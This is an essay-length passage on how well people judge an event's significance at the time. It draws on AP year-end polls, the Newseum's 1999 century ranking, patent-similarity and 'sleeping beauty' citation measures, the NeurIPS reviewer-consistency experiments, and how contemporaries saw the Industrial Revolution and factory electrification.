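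Researchers could also test historians. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which historians predict what recently released documents contain before seeing them, and say how confident they are. There are no results yet, and the tournaments would test how well historians fill gaps in the evidence, not how well they judge which events mattered. But in a similar tournament, several historians could choose the most important cables of 1979, which would show how far they agree.

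The ideal test that Risi and colleagues describe may now be partly under way. GDELT Cloud, a database of current news, uses a model to score events on qualities such as "systemic importance", based on details such as the number of deaths. Its documentation warns that these are rubric scores, not measurements. If someone preserves the scores, historians in 2060 could rate the same events and compare their ratings with the model's. They would have no scores for events that never made the news.

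### The Associated Press's stories of the year

News editors judge a wider range of events than diplomats do. Since 1936, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has asked American editors and news directors to vote for the year's top stories, according to Newser's *'An Act of Senseless Hate' Is AP's Top Story of 2018* (2018). The first poll's top story was the abdication of the British king Edward VIII.

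Editors voting in year-end polls often disagree about which stories mattered most. They largely agreed in 2005, when Hurricane Katrina received 242 first-place votes and no other story more than 18, as The Christian Science Monitor's *One more Katrina impact* (2005) reports. But in 2014, 85 voters divided their first-place votes among 15 stories, and the winner, police killings of unarmed black people, received only 22, according to the same newspaper's *Top 10 news stories of 2014* (2014). A similar entry came fifth in 2015, according to KQED's *AP Poll* (2015). That drop was a poor guide to the subject's later importance, since in 2020 the police killing of George Floyd led to some of the largest protests in American history.

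Sudden disasters and shootings often rank high on these lists. The Virginia Tech shooting ranked first in 2007, the BP oil spill in 2010 and the Parkland school shooting in 2018. A commentator at the USC Center on Communication Leadership objected to the 2010 list. He wanted a list of game-changers and said he would drop "one-off sensations", including the oil spill, the Haiti earthquake and the rescue of trapped miners in Chile. Editors would then have to forecast consequences as well as judge the news, and their choices would still depend on whose history they had in mind, since the earthquake had lasting consequences in Haiti.

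The Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Top 10 news stories won't soon fade away* (2014) says that such lists often favour events close to the end of the year. The winners show little sign of this bias. Those of 2005, 2007, 2010, 2014 and 2018 all began before September. The exceptions are the 2016 presidential election, an overwhelming choice according to the Southeast Missourian's *US election voted top news story of 2016* (2016), and the sexual misconduct allegations of 2017. The bias may be stronger lower down the lists. Events at the very end of a year can also miss the vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *Leading news organizations rank top stories of the year* (2007) notes that the editors voted that year before the assassination of Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister of Pakistan.

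In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It would be unfair to criticise editors for not voting for it, because it was one of many thousands of technical papers that year and little had yet followed from it. Anyone who cites it as something the press missed has chosen it because they know what happened next.

### The century as it looked in 1999

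One later verdict comes from the Newseum, a museum of news in Virginia, which in 1999 asked 67 journalists and scholars to rank the century's most important news events, starting from a list of 500. U.S. Newswire's *Top 100 News Events Chosen for Newseum Stories of the Century* lists the atomic bombing of Japan first, the moon landing second and Pearl Harbor third.

The voters seem not to have favored recent news. The scandal that led to President Clinton's impeachment had dominated the headlines for a year, but it ranked 53rd. The CNN anchor Judy Woodruff left it off her list despite the time she and her colleagues had spent on it, according to Deseret News' *Top 100 news stories of the century*. Only five of the 100 events date from the 1990s, compared with 20 each from the 1940s and the 1960s. Personal memory may have influenced some votes. Ben Bradlee of The Washington Post, who was 77,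 put the assassination of President Kennedy second, explaining that Kennedy had been a friend.

The Newseum's ranking puts a rough limit on how well AP's editors could have scored. They voted 63 times from 1936 to 1998, making 630 choices if they picked ten stories each time. The ranking includes only 71 events from those years, so even if each one matched a different AP story, the editors' precision would have been about 11%. This figure is a poor measure of their skill, because they chose ten stories a year and the Newseum kept about one event a year. They could have scored much higher against a list of 1,000 events.

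The editors also could not have picked every event later judged important. The Newseum's voters ranked the start of the secret American project to build an atomic bomb, including the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, 64th. Editors could not have voted for it that December because they didn't know about it. The abdication of Edward VIII, which won the first AP poll, is not among the Newseum's 100 events.

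The Newseum's list of the century's top 100 events also differs greatly from one based on the cables. It includes none of the major events that Risi and colleagues mention from the highest-scoring cables, such as the Iranian Revolution. It does include eight events from 1973–1979. Two concern Watergate, two concern Vietnam and one is the Supreme Court's decision to legalise abortion. The other three, which even a perfect reader of diplomatic cables would probably have missed, are the first mass-market personal computers, the founding of Microsoft and the birth of the first test-tube baby.

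Even within the United States, people ranked the century's events differently. In a Gallup poll, 58% of adults called the Civil Rights Act of 1964 one of the century's most important events, and 50% said the same of the moon landing. The Newseum's voters put the Act 26th and the moon landing second. The GW Hatchet's *Rank and file silliness* (1999) argued that journalists should have left such ratings to historians. But Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who took part, called the order "very artificial and fictitious".

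Schlesinger ranked the computer and the microchip in his top ten because he thought they had transformed civilisation, whereas wars vanish from memory. The full panel ranked the first computer 42nd and the patenting of the microchip 51st. A panel voting today, after 27 more years of computing, would probably rank both higher. An editor who had singled out the microchip in 1959 would then look more perceptive than in 1999, even though what she knew in 1959 would be the same.

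## Patents and scientific papers measured by what followed them

The Newseum's voters ranked the patenting of the microchip 51st among the century's news events. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010 instead of relying on votes, and found Robert Noyce's 1961 microchip patent to be among the most important.

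Patents and scientific papers are useful evidence about foresight because patent offices and libraries keep the failures along with the successes. Later patents and papers also show which earlier ones people built on, and when.

### New wording that later patents resemble

Kelly and colleagues count a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from the patents before it and resembles the patents after it. The calculation has five steps:

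1. Give each word in a patent a weight, which is higher if the patent uses the word often and few earlier patents contain it.
2. Compare the weighted words of two patents to get a similarity between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
3. Add up the patent's similarity to every patent filed in the five years before it. This is its backward similarity, BS.
4. Add up its similarity to every patent filed in the ten years after it. This is its forward similarity, FS.
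5. Divide the second sum by the first to get the score, q.

q = FS / BS

Language changes and the number of patents grows, so the researchers adjust each patent's score by subtracting the average for its year of issue. They define breakthroughs as the patents in the top 10% after this adjustment.

In this invented example, each patent has only three predecessors and four successors:

| Patent | Similarity to earlier patents | BS | Similarity to later patents | FS | q |
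|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Routine improvement | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Oddity | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A patent examiner could calculate BS on the day of filing and identify the routine improvement. But the pioneer and the oddity have the same BS, and only later patents can distinguish them. "This patent is a breakthrough" is therefore a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, and on this definition nobody can confirm it for ten years.

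The first step also corrects for a kind of hindsight. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which appeared in tens of thousands of patents over the next century. The standard way of weighting words counts how many documents in the whole collection contain a phrase, so "alternating current" would count as common and Tesla would get little credit for it. Kelly and colleagues count only the patents that came before the earlier one in each pair, so when they compare Tesla's patent with a General Motors patent from 1990, they weight the phrase by how rare it was in 1888.

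To check the method, the researchers collected about 250 famous patents from online lists. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by the new method and above 54% by citations. After an adjustment for the year of the patent, the figures were 78% and 75%. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from older patents, because the patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent has no recorded citations before 1956, and had 10 by 2018. A five-year-old's 2002 patent for a "Method of swinging on a swing" had 11, including some from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

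The famous patents' average rank of 78% is well above the 50% expected by chance. But if the top 10% are breakthroughs, that average implies that at least 13% of the famous patents were not among them. The patents for pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom 20%.

Even scores based on one year of later patents, rather than the full ten, modestly helped to predict citations in the years after that. The researchers compared patents of the same type, owner and year, and allowed for the citations each had already received. Patents with a score at the 90th percentile went on to receive 20–25% more citations than those with a middling score.

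Textual similarity does not establish influence, since two inventors may use the same words because both are responding to an unpatented discovery. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their score may undervalue inventions whose effects took more than ten years to appear, and may overvalue patents in a field where patenting suddenly becomes popular, as it did in software. Their way of comparing texts is also fairly crude. According to *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024), newer language models match people's judgements of patent similarity significantly better.

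### A Victorian index of English patents

English inventors of the Industrial Revolution did not have to cite earlier patents, so Nuvolari and Tartari (2011), in *Bennet Woodcroft and the Value of English Patents, 1617-1841*, counted mentions in other publications instead. In 1855 Bennet Woodcroft, an inventor in charge of indexing for the patent commissioners, published a list of the technical journals, books and law reports that mentioned each patent. Nuvolari and Tartari counted these references for 9,210 patents, using the slightly fuller 1862 edition. Because technical publishing was growing, they divided each count by the average for patents of the same period.

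About a quarter of the patents had no references. James Watt's 1769 patent for the separate condenser, which made steam engines far more efficient, had 19 references, while William Symington's patent for an improved version of an older engine had two.

The researchers then checked whether patents on four modern lists had unusually many references. They reported the results as odds ratios, so a ratio of 4 for the top 1% means that a listed patent had four times the odds of an unlisted one of being in the top 1% by references.

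| Modern list | Patents | Odds ratio, top 10% | Odds ratio, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents of inventors in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography | 723 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Baker's list of the most important British patents (1976) | 137 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Patents of Allen's "great inventors" (2009) | 133 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| Patents of Allen's ten "macro inventors" (2009) | 27 | 5.7 | 24.3 |

The overlap is small, even though these ratios sound very high. The ratio of 12.2 implies that 13 of Baker's 137 patents were among the 90 or so with the most references, compared with the one or two expected by chance. If we treat the index as a forecast of Baker's list, its precision is 14% and its recall is 9%.

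The modern lists do not match each other closely either. The inventors in the Dictionary of National Biography held 55 of Baker's 137 patents and 668 others, so only about 8% of their patents are on Baker's list. One reason is that the Dictionary-based list includes every patent a famous inventor took out, however minor.

The index is better evidence of lasting agreement about which patents mattered than of foresight. Woodcroft compiled it decades after most of the important patents, and his sources included histories and legal textbooks. Most of Watt's 19 references are law reports or books on patent law, and the oldest technical journal among them first appeared in 1794, 25 years after his patent. Nuvolari and Tartari stopped at 1841 so that every patent would have at least ten years to attract attention. Their results show that Victorian engineers and lawyers noticed many of the same patents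 as modern historians, but the historians may have learned which ones to notice partly from Victorian books.

Contemporaries also had to sort through many useless patents, because the English office registered patents without checking whether the inventions could work. Nuvolari and Tartari cite a study of 2,010 nineteenth-century British steam patents, 18% of which were for perpetual-motion machines or other impossible devices. More than half of these date from after 1860, by which time physicists had shown that perpetual motion was impossible.

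Counting patents would also have misled people about when the important inventions arrived. Half of all the patents in the sample date from after 1823, but half of the most visible 0.5% had appeared by 1794, almost thirty years earlier.

Measures based on patents miss inventions that nobody patented. Only about 12% of the British inventions at the Great Exhibition of 1851 had patents, and the share ranged from 2% for paper and printing to 30% for manufacturing machinery.

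### Papers that nobody cited for years

A sleeping beauty is a scientific paper that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly cite heavily. The term comes from van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, who defined these papers by three measurements:

- **Length of sleep:** five to ten years after publication.
- **Depth of sleep:** at most one citation a year on average for a deep sleep, or between one and two for a lighter one.
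- **Intensity of awakening:** more than 20 citations in the next four years.

Of about a million articles published in 1988, 48 met the third condition after ten years of deep sleep, and another 311 did so after a lighter sleep. Together they make up about one article in 2,800.

The most extreme case van Raan found was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans. Nobody else cited it for ten years, and then it received 64 citations in four years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon Romans had described, and a colleague remembered the old paper, probably because Romans had written it at the same institute. If that colleague had forgotten it, the paper might have remained unnoticed, though it would have been just as valuable.

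Van Raan's thresholds are arbitrary, since a paper with 20 citations after its sleep is hardly different from one with 21. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced them with a single score, the beauty coefficient B. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then measure how far the paper fell below that line in each year:

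B = sum of (L − C) / max(1, C), over the years from publication to the peak

C is the number of citations the paper received in a given year, and L is the height of the line in that year. Dividing by C lowers the score of papers that were already attracting citations. Suppose a paper receives no citations in its year of publication or the next three years, then eight in the year after that. The line rises by two a year, so the paper falls short of it by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, and B is 12. A paper whose citations rose along the line would have a B of 0.

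The researchers calculated B for 22.4 million papers from across the sciences and social sciences, some more than a century old, and for 384,649 physics papers. They left out papers with no citations, which numbered almost 13 million in the larger collection. They found no gap in the scores separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional.

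This conclusion depends heavily on the cutoff, because delayed recognition is common in mild forms and very rare in extreme ones. A paper needed a B of about 33 to be in the top 1%. One with no citations until its tenth year, and eight in that year, would score 36, so the top 1% includes papers whose late success was quite modest. Van Raan counted much rarer cases, and he too found no sharp boundary between them and milder ones.

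Chance alone does not seem to produce the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among the physics papers, so that each paper still cited only earlier ones, no paper scored above 30. With the real citations, some scored more than 1,000.

Many of the extreme cases became useful in a field other than their own. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points introduced what is now a standard way of simplifying large datasets, but its citations took off only around 2002. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide took off in 2007, three years after physicists isolated the related material graphene. Even an excellent chemist in 1958 could not have known that the recipe would matter for this reason.

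Still, people who ignore a neglected paper almost always turn out to be right. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years will become sleeping beauties. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that most unnoticed articles stay unnoticed because they are not interesting. This is a reason to doubt researchers who say their work is uncited because they are ahead of their time. But citations measure whether people used a paper, so they can't be used to count the papers that would have been valuable if anyone had found them.

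### How AI reviewers' scores compare with later citations

Authors, readers and luck all affect citations, so they are indirect evidence of what people foresaw. Conference reviewers state their judgements before publication. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning, received 1,678 papers in 2014. Its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of them at random and sent each to two separate committees. The results for the 166 papers that completed the process appear in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*:

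| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed about 43 of the papers they both reviewed, or 26%, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other chose. If both had picked papers at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate, each would have accepted 23.5% of the other's choices. The reviewers therefore shared some standards, but a different committee would have accepted a very different set of papers.

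The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the randomness of reviewing at another AI conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025, gives the overall rate of disagreement in the 2021 experiment as 23%.

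Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones, many of which had appeared elsewhere. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two papers picked at random, the one reviewers rated higher ended up with more citations. Guessing would give 50%. The conversion is approximate because it assumes that both measures follow bell curves.

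| What reviewers rated | Papers | Correlation with citations | Chance of picking the more cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 | 52% |
| Potential for major impact | Accepted | 0.16 | 55% |
| Confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 | 58% |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 | 57% |

The first correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. The other three are statistically significant, so the reviewers did better than chance, though only slightly. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

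Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. A correlation of 0.22 is too weak to justify "good". Some of the contrast may also arise because accepted papers had all scored well, and a score predicts less when it varies less. The researchers could not trace 584 of the rejected papers. If most of those had low scores and few citations, the true correlation for rejected papers would be higher.

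Reviewers based the quality score on things such as whether a paper was sound and original, and a sound paper may interest few people, so it would be unfair to treat the score as a failed forecast. The closest thing to a forecast was a separate question about whether the work might have a major impact on part of the field. Reviewers' answers to that question predicted citations only weakly, and less well than their confidence in their own reviews did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers would also find easier to use.

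More reviewers might have made the answers about impact more useful. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, so much of what each committee said was noise. A standard statistical correction for noise, dividing 0.16 by the square root of 0.27, suggests that the average answer of a very large group would have a correlation of about 0.3 with citations. The estimate is rough because the 0.27 includes rejected papers and the 0.16 does not. The same correction hardly helps the quality score, because the committees already agreed fairly well on quality, with a correlation of 0.55, and their scores for accepted papers had almost no relationship to citations.

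Nobody can use these figures to test the decision to accept or reject a paper, because acceptance gives a paper an audience and so helps to cause the citations that later appear to justify the choice. The National Assembly similarly helped to make the storming of the Bastille significant. Citation counts also leave out some of what makes AI research matter. Cortes and Lawrence note that these counts do not measure adoption by industry, use in public policy or public awareness. A method that a company keeps secret gets no citations, even if hundreds of millions of people use a product based on it.

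A fair test of whether a language model can predict which papers will have an impact would use papers published after its training data ends. Hindsight would spoil a test on the papers of 2014, as it would with the diplomatic cables. Researchers would have to wait for the new papers to be cited, and even seven years, the wait Cortes and Lawrence allowed, would be too short to capture the impact of a paper like Romans's.

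## Slow transitions in industry and electricity

A new way of powering machines can take several decades to change an economy, so people may live through much of the change without knowing how far it will go. The usual example is Britain's Industrial Revolution, which historians generally date from about 1760 to 1830. In those years cotton spinning moved into factories, and steam engines began to replace water, wind and muscle. Some historians say that people at the time did not notice the change.

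### What British writers noticed

In *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, Riello and O'Brien (2004) suggest that for several decades most of the population, most of the aristocracy and many famous writers seemed unaware that they were living through a transition to a modern world. They include Jane Austen, Wordsworth and Byron among these writers, along with the economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo. The classical economists wrote mainly about how income is distributed and what laws markets need, and very little about technology.

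Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that commerce and manufactures had been "continually advancing" since the reign of Elizabeth I, according to the Open University. He described two centuries of gradual improvement, with no take-off in his own time. But James Watt had patented his improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright his spinning machine only seven years earlier, so Smith had little chance to see their effects.

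Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, calls the idea that contemporaries were unaware "patently false", and a good deal of evidence supports him. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, finds the word "revolution" as early as 1789, when the journalist William Combe wrote that Arkwright's machine portended "a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". In 1812 the poet Robert Southey complained that machinery had caused a "moral revolution" within forty years, mostly for the worse. In 1814 the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". In 1815 Robert Owen, who ran a cotton mill, argued that the spread of manufactures was giving the country's people a new character.

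People also argued about machines at length. Ricardo, though listed among the unaware, added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his main book because he was concerned about how machines affected employment. Parliament passed its first Factory Act in 1802, and by the 1830s a mass movement was campaigning to limit the factory day to ten hours. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) concludes that many contemporaries had "little doubt" about the scale and importance of industrial change.

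Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Mokyr, Hardy, and Berg and Hudson all quote the same passage from Colquhoun, which suggests that few passages are as clear. Colquhoun was also writing in a tradition, dating from the late seventeenth century, of measuring and proclaiming the nation's growing wealth. Writers who always report progress will be right in a period of great progress, whether or not they have noticed a change.

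Both sides cite the economic historian E. A. Wrigley. *Hands hidden, change unseen* (Kennedy, 2001) credits him with showing that Smith and his contemporaries had no real awareness of what historians now call the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr cites him for the point that Smith, Ricardo and Malthus knew as much as anyone about the new technology. The two claims are compatible because most political economists of the time knew about the machines but believed, largely on theoretical grounds, that growth could not continue indefinitely. The growth that followed is a large part of what makes the period significant now.

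They also had a practical reason for doubt. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and people feared that wartime conditions had artificially inflated its manufacturing. The slumps that followed the peace seemed to confirm this fear. Mokyr thinks nobody in 1815 could have told whether the progress was temporary.

Hardy dates the change in opinion to the recovery of the early 1820s, when people could look back on fifty years of industrial growth that had outlasted the war. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone returning after thirty years away would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". Two years later he backed a campaign for a statue of Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor had received before. British politicians recognised the transition while it was still going on, about half a century after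 the patents of 1769. They could not have done so much sooner by Andrew Abbott's standard, which counts a change as a turning point only if the new course lasts.

### How the change got its name

Liverpool described a transformation without calling it an industrial revolution. According to Riello and O'Brien, the term first became common among French, Belgian and German writers. They list the Frenchmen Otto in 1799, Chaptal in 1819 and Blanqui in 1837, the Belgian Briavoinne in 1839 and the German Friedrich Engels in the 1840s. The term became popular in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884.

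Many foreigners believed, wrongly in Riello and O'Brien's view, that Britain had defeated Napoleon because its economy was so modern. The phrase "industrial revolution" gave them a British counterpart to France's political revolution and helped them explain why the French one had failed.

This was a new concept, but people seem to have been held back more by uncertainty about the outcome than by the lack of a name. Combe, Southey and Liverpool could all say that something large had happened, but in 1815 they lacked evidence that it would last, and a better phrase would not have given them any.

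The name also affected which events people later remembered. Hardy points out that politicians relied on export and import figures, which showed the rise of cotton very clearly but drew attention away from craft workshops and from the earlier movement of workers into manufacturing and commerce. *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes how both sides of the British argument over tariffs between about 1890 and 1914 used this history to support their policies. Free traders emphasised slow growth before 1760 and the liberating effects of free trade afterwards, while supporters of tariffs preferred a gradual history in which the state and the empire had helped industry along.

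### What foreign visitors saw

Riello and O'Brien read about 90 diaries and travel books by visitors from continental Europe and the United States, and drew on about 70 of them, mainly from 1815 to 1851. The visitors described steam engines doing the work of people and animals, iron replacing wood, and huge buildings where hundreds of people worked together. One of them, Escher, saw so many factory chimneys that he felt he might be in Egypt, among the obelisks.

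Visitors seem to have been more aware than residents that a new type of economy was emerging. Before mid-century, educated British people reacted to the parts of the process they could see, such as a mill or a crowded town, and lacked a view of the whole country. A foreigner could compare Manchester with home, and with the English countryside he had crossed to get there. Visitors were also puzzled that the aristocracy had kept its authority in an industrial country. Tocqueville thought it had done so because people in every class hoped they might rise into it. Many visitors correctly predicted that Britain would avoid a social revolution.

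Foreign visitors to Britain were much less successful at judging what the new economy meant for everyone else. Most deplored its effects and did not see Britain as a model for Europe. Almost no western European visitors thought catching up would be especially hard. The Italian traveller Beltrami warned that commercial industry waxes and wanes like the moon, whereas farming is permanent. An American, Nathaniel Carter, inspected a Manchester cotton mill and judged it far inferior to some at home. The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that foreigners marvelled at the ships, bridges and gaslights but never asked what had produced them.

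Riello and O'Brien acknowledge that their sample is not representative. Travellers also wrote about whatever was unfamiliar and left out what Britain shared with their own countries. Some had read earlier travel books and found what those books had led them to expect. Few made remarks like that of the German writer Johann Georg Kohl, who was surprised in the early 1840s that small domestic cloth makers still survived around Leeds. The accounts are good evidence that people could recognise the new industry when they saw it, but the accounts exaggerate how much of Britain it had reached.

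### Why the signal was weak

Industry had left few marks on southern England, East Anglia and most of Wales, Scotland and Ireland. The ruling class lived mainly on country estates and spent part of the year in London or Bath, so its members could easily think industrial change was confined to a few districts.

Nobody had national statistics that could have corrected this impression. Before the first census in 1801, a significant minority of educated people believed the population was stagnant or falling, although it was growing fast. Owen wrote in 1820 that Britain's new productive power was enormous but that nobody could estimate it accurately "for want of proper data".

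Better data might not have helped him much, because the economy as a whole was growing slowly. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that showed rapid growth by the early nineteenth century. C. Knick Harley's 1982 estimates showed much slower growth. Nicholas Crafts published his own estimates in 1985, and he and Harley combined their work in 1992.

| Estimate of British industrial output | Period | Growth a year |
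|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | Early nineteenth century | About 4% |
| Harley, 1982 | 1770–1815 | 1.5–1.7% |
| Crafts, 1985 | 1770–1815 | 2.15% |
| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | 1770–1815 | 1.5% |
| Harley, 1982 | 1815–1841 | 2.9–3.3% |
| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | 1815–1841 | 3.0% |

Harley's estimates of national income growth are lower still, at 1.3% a year up to 1815 and 2.2% afterwards, compared with a peak of about 3% in Deane and Cole. Much of that growth only kept up with the population. Income per person rose by 0.33% a year between 1770 and 1815, or about 7% in twenty years, a gain that one bad harvest could easily hide.

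The revision depends heavily on how much weight each industry gets. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or roughly 7% a year. Suppose that every other industry grew by 1% a year. If cotton made up 6% of industrial output at the start, total output would initially grow by

0.06 × 7% + 0.94 × 1% ≈ 1.4% a year.

If cotton made up 12%, the answer would be about 1.7%. Harley argued that Walther Hoffmann had in effect made this mistake in an older index. Hoffmann assumed that industries without data had grown as fast as the average of those with data, which doubled the weight of cotton and iron. On either weighting, observers would have seen explosive growth in the cotton trade but very little in industry as a whole.

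### Whether "revolution" is the right word

Berg and Hudson doubt that the revised figures are reliable enough to support the conclusions drawn from them. Crafts relied on estimates of how many people worked in each occupation, and the scholar who helped compile them warned that the errors for large groups could reach 60%. The estimates came mainly from burial records, which contain little information about the work of women and children, who were a growing part of the industrial workforce. Crafts's sample of industries also left out metal wares, food processing, chemicals and engineering. Berg and Hudson think these gaps make growth look slower than it was.

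They also object to judging industrial change by growth. Papermakers adopted machines and factories while their output grew slowly, whereas coal mining expanded quickly with manual methods. A country can therefore change how it makes things well before its total output reflects the change.

In 1997, Peter Temin used exports to argue that improvements were widespread in British industry. Britain exported soap, pottery, silverware and many other goods, which he thought it would not have done if only cotton and iron had improved. Crafts and Harley replied with a model in which a fast-growing population and limited farmland produced the same pattern of trade, so exports alone cannot show how widespread the improvements were.

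Some historians would drop the name "Industrial Revolution". Rondo Cameron called it a misnomer in 1982, and Jonathan Clark wrote in 1986 that historians trying to explain the Industrial Revolution had been "chasing a shadow". Mokyr defends the term, arguing that the changes of 1760–1830 dwarfed those of the previous seventy years and, unlike earlier bursts of growth, did not fade. He also says that no test can settle the matter, because national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster. Crafts and Harley themselves accept that Britain's growth between 1750 and 1850 was historically unique.

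Mokyr has the stronger argument about the name, because a change can be revolutionary in its effects without being quick. But the revised figures make the supposedly unaware contemporaries look more sensible. A Sussex landowner who saw little change in 1800 was fairly accurate about most of the economy. The pattern is not obvious in hindsight either, since historians have far more data than Owen had and still disagree about what happened and how fast.

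### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

Electrification is a useful second case because its statistics are much better. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that measured productivity was growing slowly while computers spread quickly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out a similar pattern with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He adapted a remark about computers by the economist Robert Solow, writing that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

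Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had invented usable light bulbs by the end of the 1870s, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). By 1889 American factories had a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about a quarter of 1% of their total power. Ten years later, motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power, and only 3% of American homes had electric light. Electricity's share of factory power passed half in about 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

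Much of the delay came from the way factories worked. They went through four arrangements:

1. **Steam and line shafts.** A central engine turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Every shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building.
2. **Electric line shafts.** The owner replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
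3. **Group drive.** Several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines, which wasted less power.
4. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, so the owner could place machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft.

The last arrangement brought the largest gains. Factories could spread out on a single floor, and materials moved through them faster. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting, and workers could change one department without stopping the others.

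In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell still described electricity mainly as a convenient way of carrying power from one place to another. By the middle or end of that decade, manufacturers were beginning to think about how it could distribute power inside a factory. Most of the delay after that was financial. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners would have lost money by scrapping steam-powered factories that still worked. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914–1917, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a chance to build new plants designed around it. Some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

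Productivity growth sped up as American manufacturers built the new factories. For about three decades, their output relative to the labour and capital they used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Changes in the labor market were probably a common cause too. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and these labor market changes together. They find that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified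 more, but this correlation can't show how much each change contributed.

The dynamo is also a poor basis for optimism about other technologies, because David chose a case in which the gains eventually came. Nobody could have told from the productivity figures of 1900 whether electricity would be a slow success or a disappointment, and the same is true of a slow start for computers or AI. David (1989) had earlier warned that the comparison between dynamos and computers has many limitations if taken too literally.

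### Choosing a decisive date

A historian of electrification has several dates to choose from.

| Date | What happened in the United States | What a well-informed person could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | Edison began to sell electric power. | Customers would pay for it. |
| 1883 | Motors began to drive factory machines. | Small motors worked. |
| Mid- to late 1890s | Manufacturers began to rethink power inside factories. | Factories could be laid out differently. |
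| About 1919 | Electricity passed half of factory power. | Most factory power was now electric. |
| 1919–1929 | Productivity in manufacturing surged. | Output was rising quickly, for reasons that were hard to separate. |

The best date depends on what the historian wants to explain. For the origins of the electrical industry, 1882 is a good date, because later users depended on companies that generated and sold power. For the effect on manufacturing, about 1919 is much better. David Edgerton's test, which compares a technology with what people would otherwise have used, supports the later date. If motors had vanished from American factories in 1890, steam engines could have done nearly all the same work at a similar cost. By the 1920s, many factories had layouts that steam engines could not have powered.

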